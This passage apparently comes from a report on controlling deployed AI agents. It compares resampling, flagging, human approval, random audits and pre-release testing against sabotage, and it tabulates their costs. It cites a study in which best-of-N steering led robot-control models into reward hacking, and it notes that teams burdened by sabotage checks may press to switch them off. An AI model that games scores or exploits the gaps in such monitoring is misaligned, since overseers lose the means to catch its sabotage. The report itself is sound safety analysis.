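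A simpler method is to draw *n* actions and use the one with the best score. It has a similar limit, because it makes any given action at most *n* times as likely. The company could use its three draws of every action this way, which would at most triple the risk from an honest but fallible agent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a related limit on how far the results can move from the model's usual behaviour, and notes that this limit disappears if *n* can grow without end.

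*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a compromise on robot-control models, choosing at random among 75 candidate actions but favouring those with high scores. When the preference for high scores was too strong, the method picked actions that had been mistakenly scored too high. When it was too weak, most of the benefit was lost. No setting was best for every kind of scoring error.

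### Every task, flagged tasks or before release

Testing before release has a fixed cost for each version of the agent. At $0.11 per action, a 20-action test costs $2.20 in computing, plus the pay of the people who design the test and judge the result.

| Measure | Where the cost falls | Approximate cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One redraw per flag | Flagged tasks | $160 to $1,400 a day |
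| Human approval of every flag | Flagged tasks | 200 hours a day |
| Three draws of every action | Every task | $2,500 to $16,000 a day |
| New opening text before every action | Every task | $59,000 a day |
| Random audits of 0.5% of actions | A random sample of the work | 50 hours a day |
| 1,000 tests | Before release | $2,200 per version |
| Replays of three million old tasks | Before release | $6.6 million per version |

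A fixed cost adds less to each task when a company uses its agent a lot. If each version lasts 100 days and the company runs 500,000 tasks in that time, 1,000 tests add less than half a cent per task. For a company that runs 5,000 tasks in the same period, those tests would add 44 cents per task.

Measures that apply only to flagged tasks reduce usefulness little on average, but they affect some teams more than others. A check for sabotage will probably flag changes to passwords and permissions more often than spelling corrections. The engineers responsible for the login system would then wait the longest and have the strongest reason to ask the company to turn the check off.
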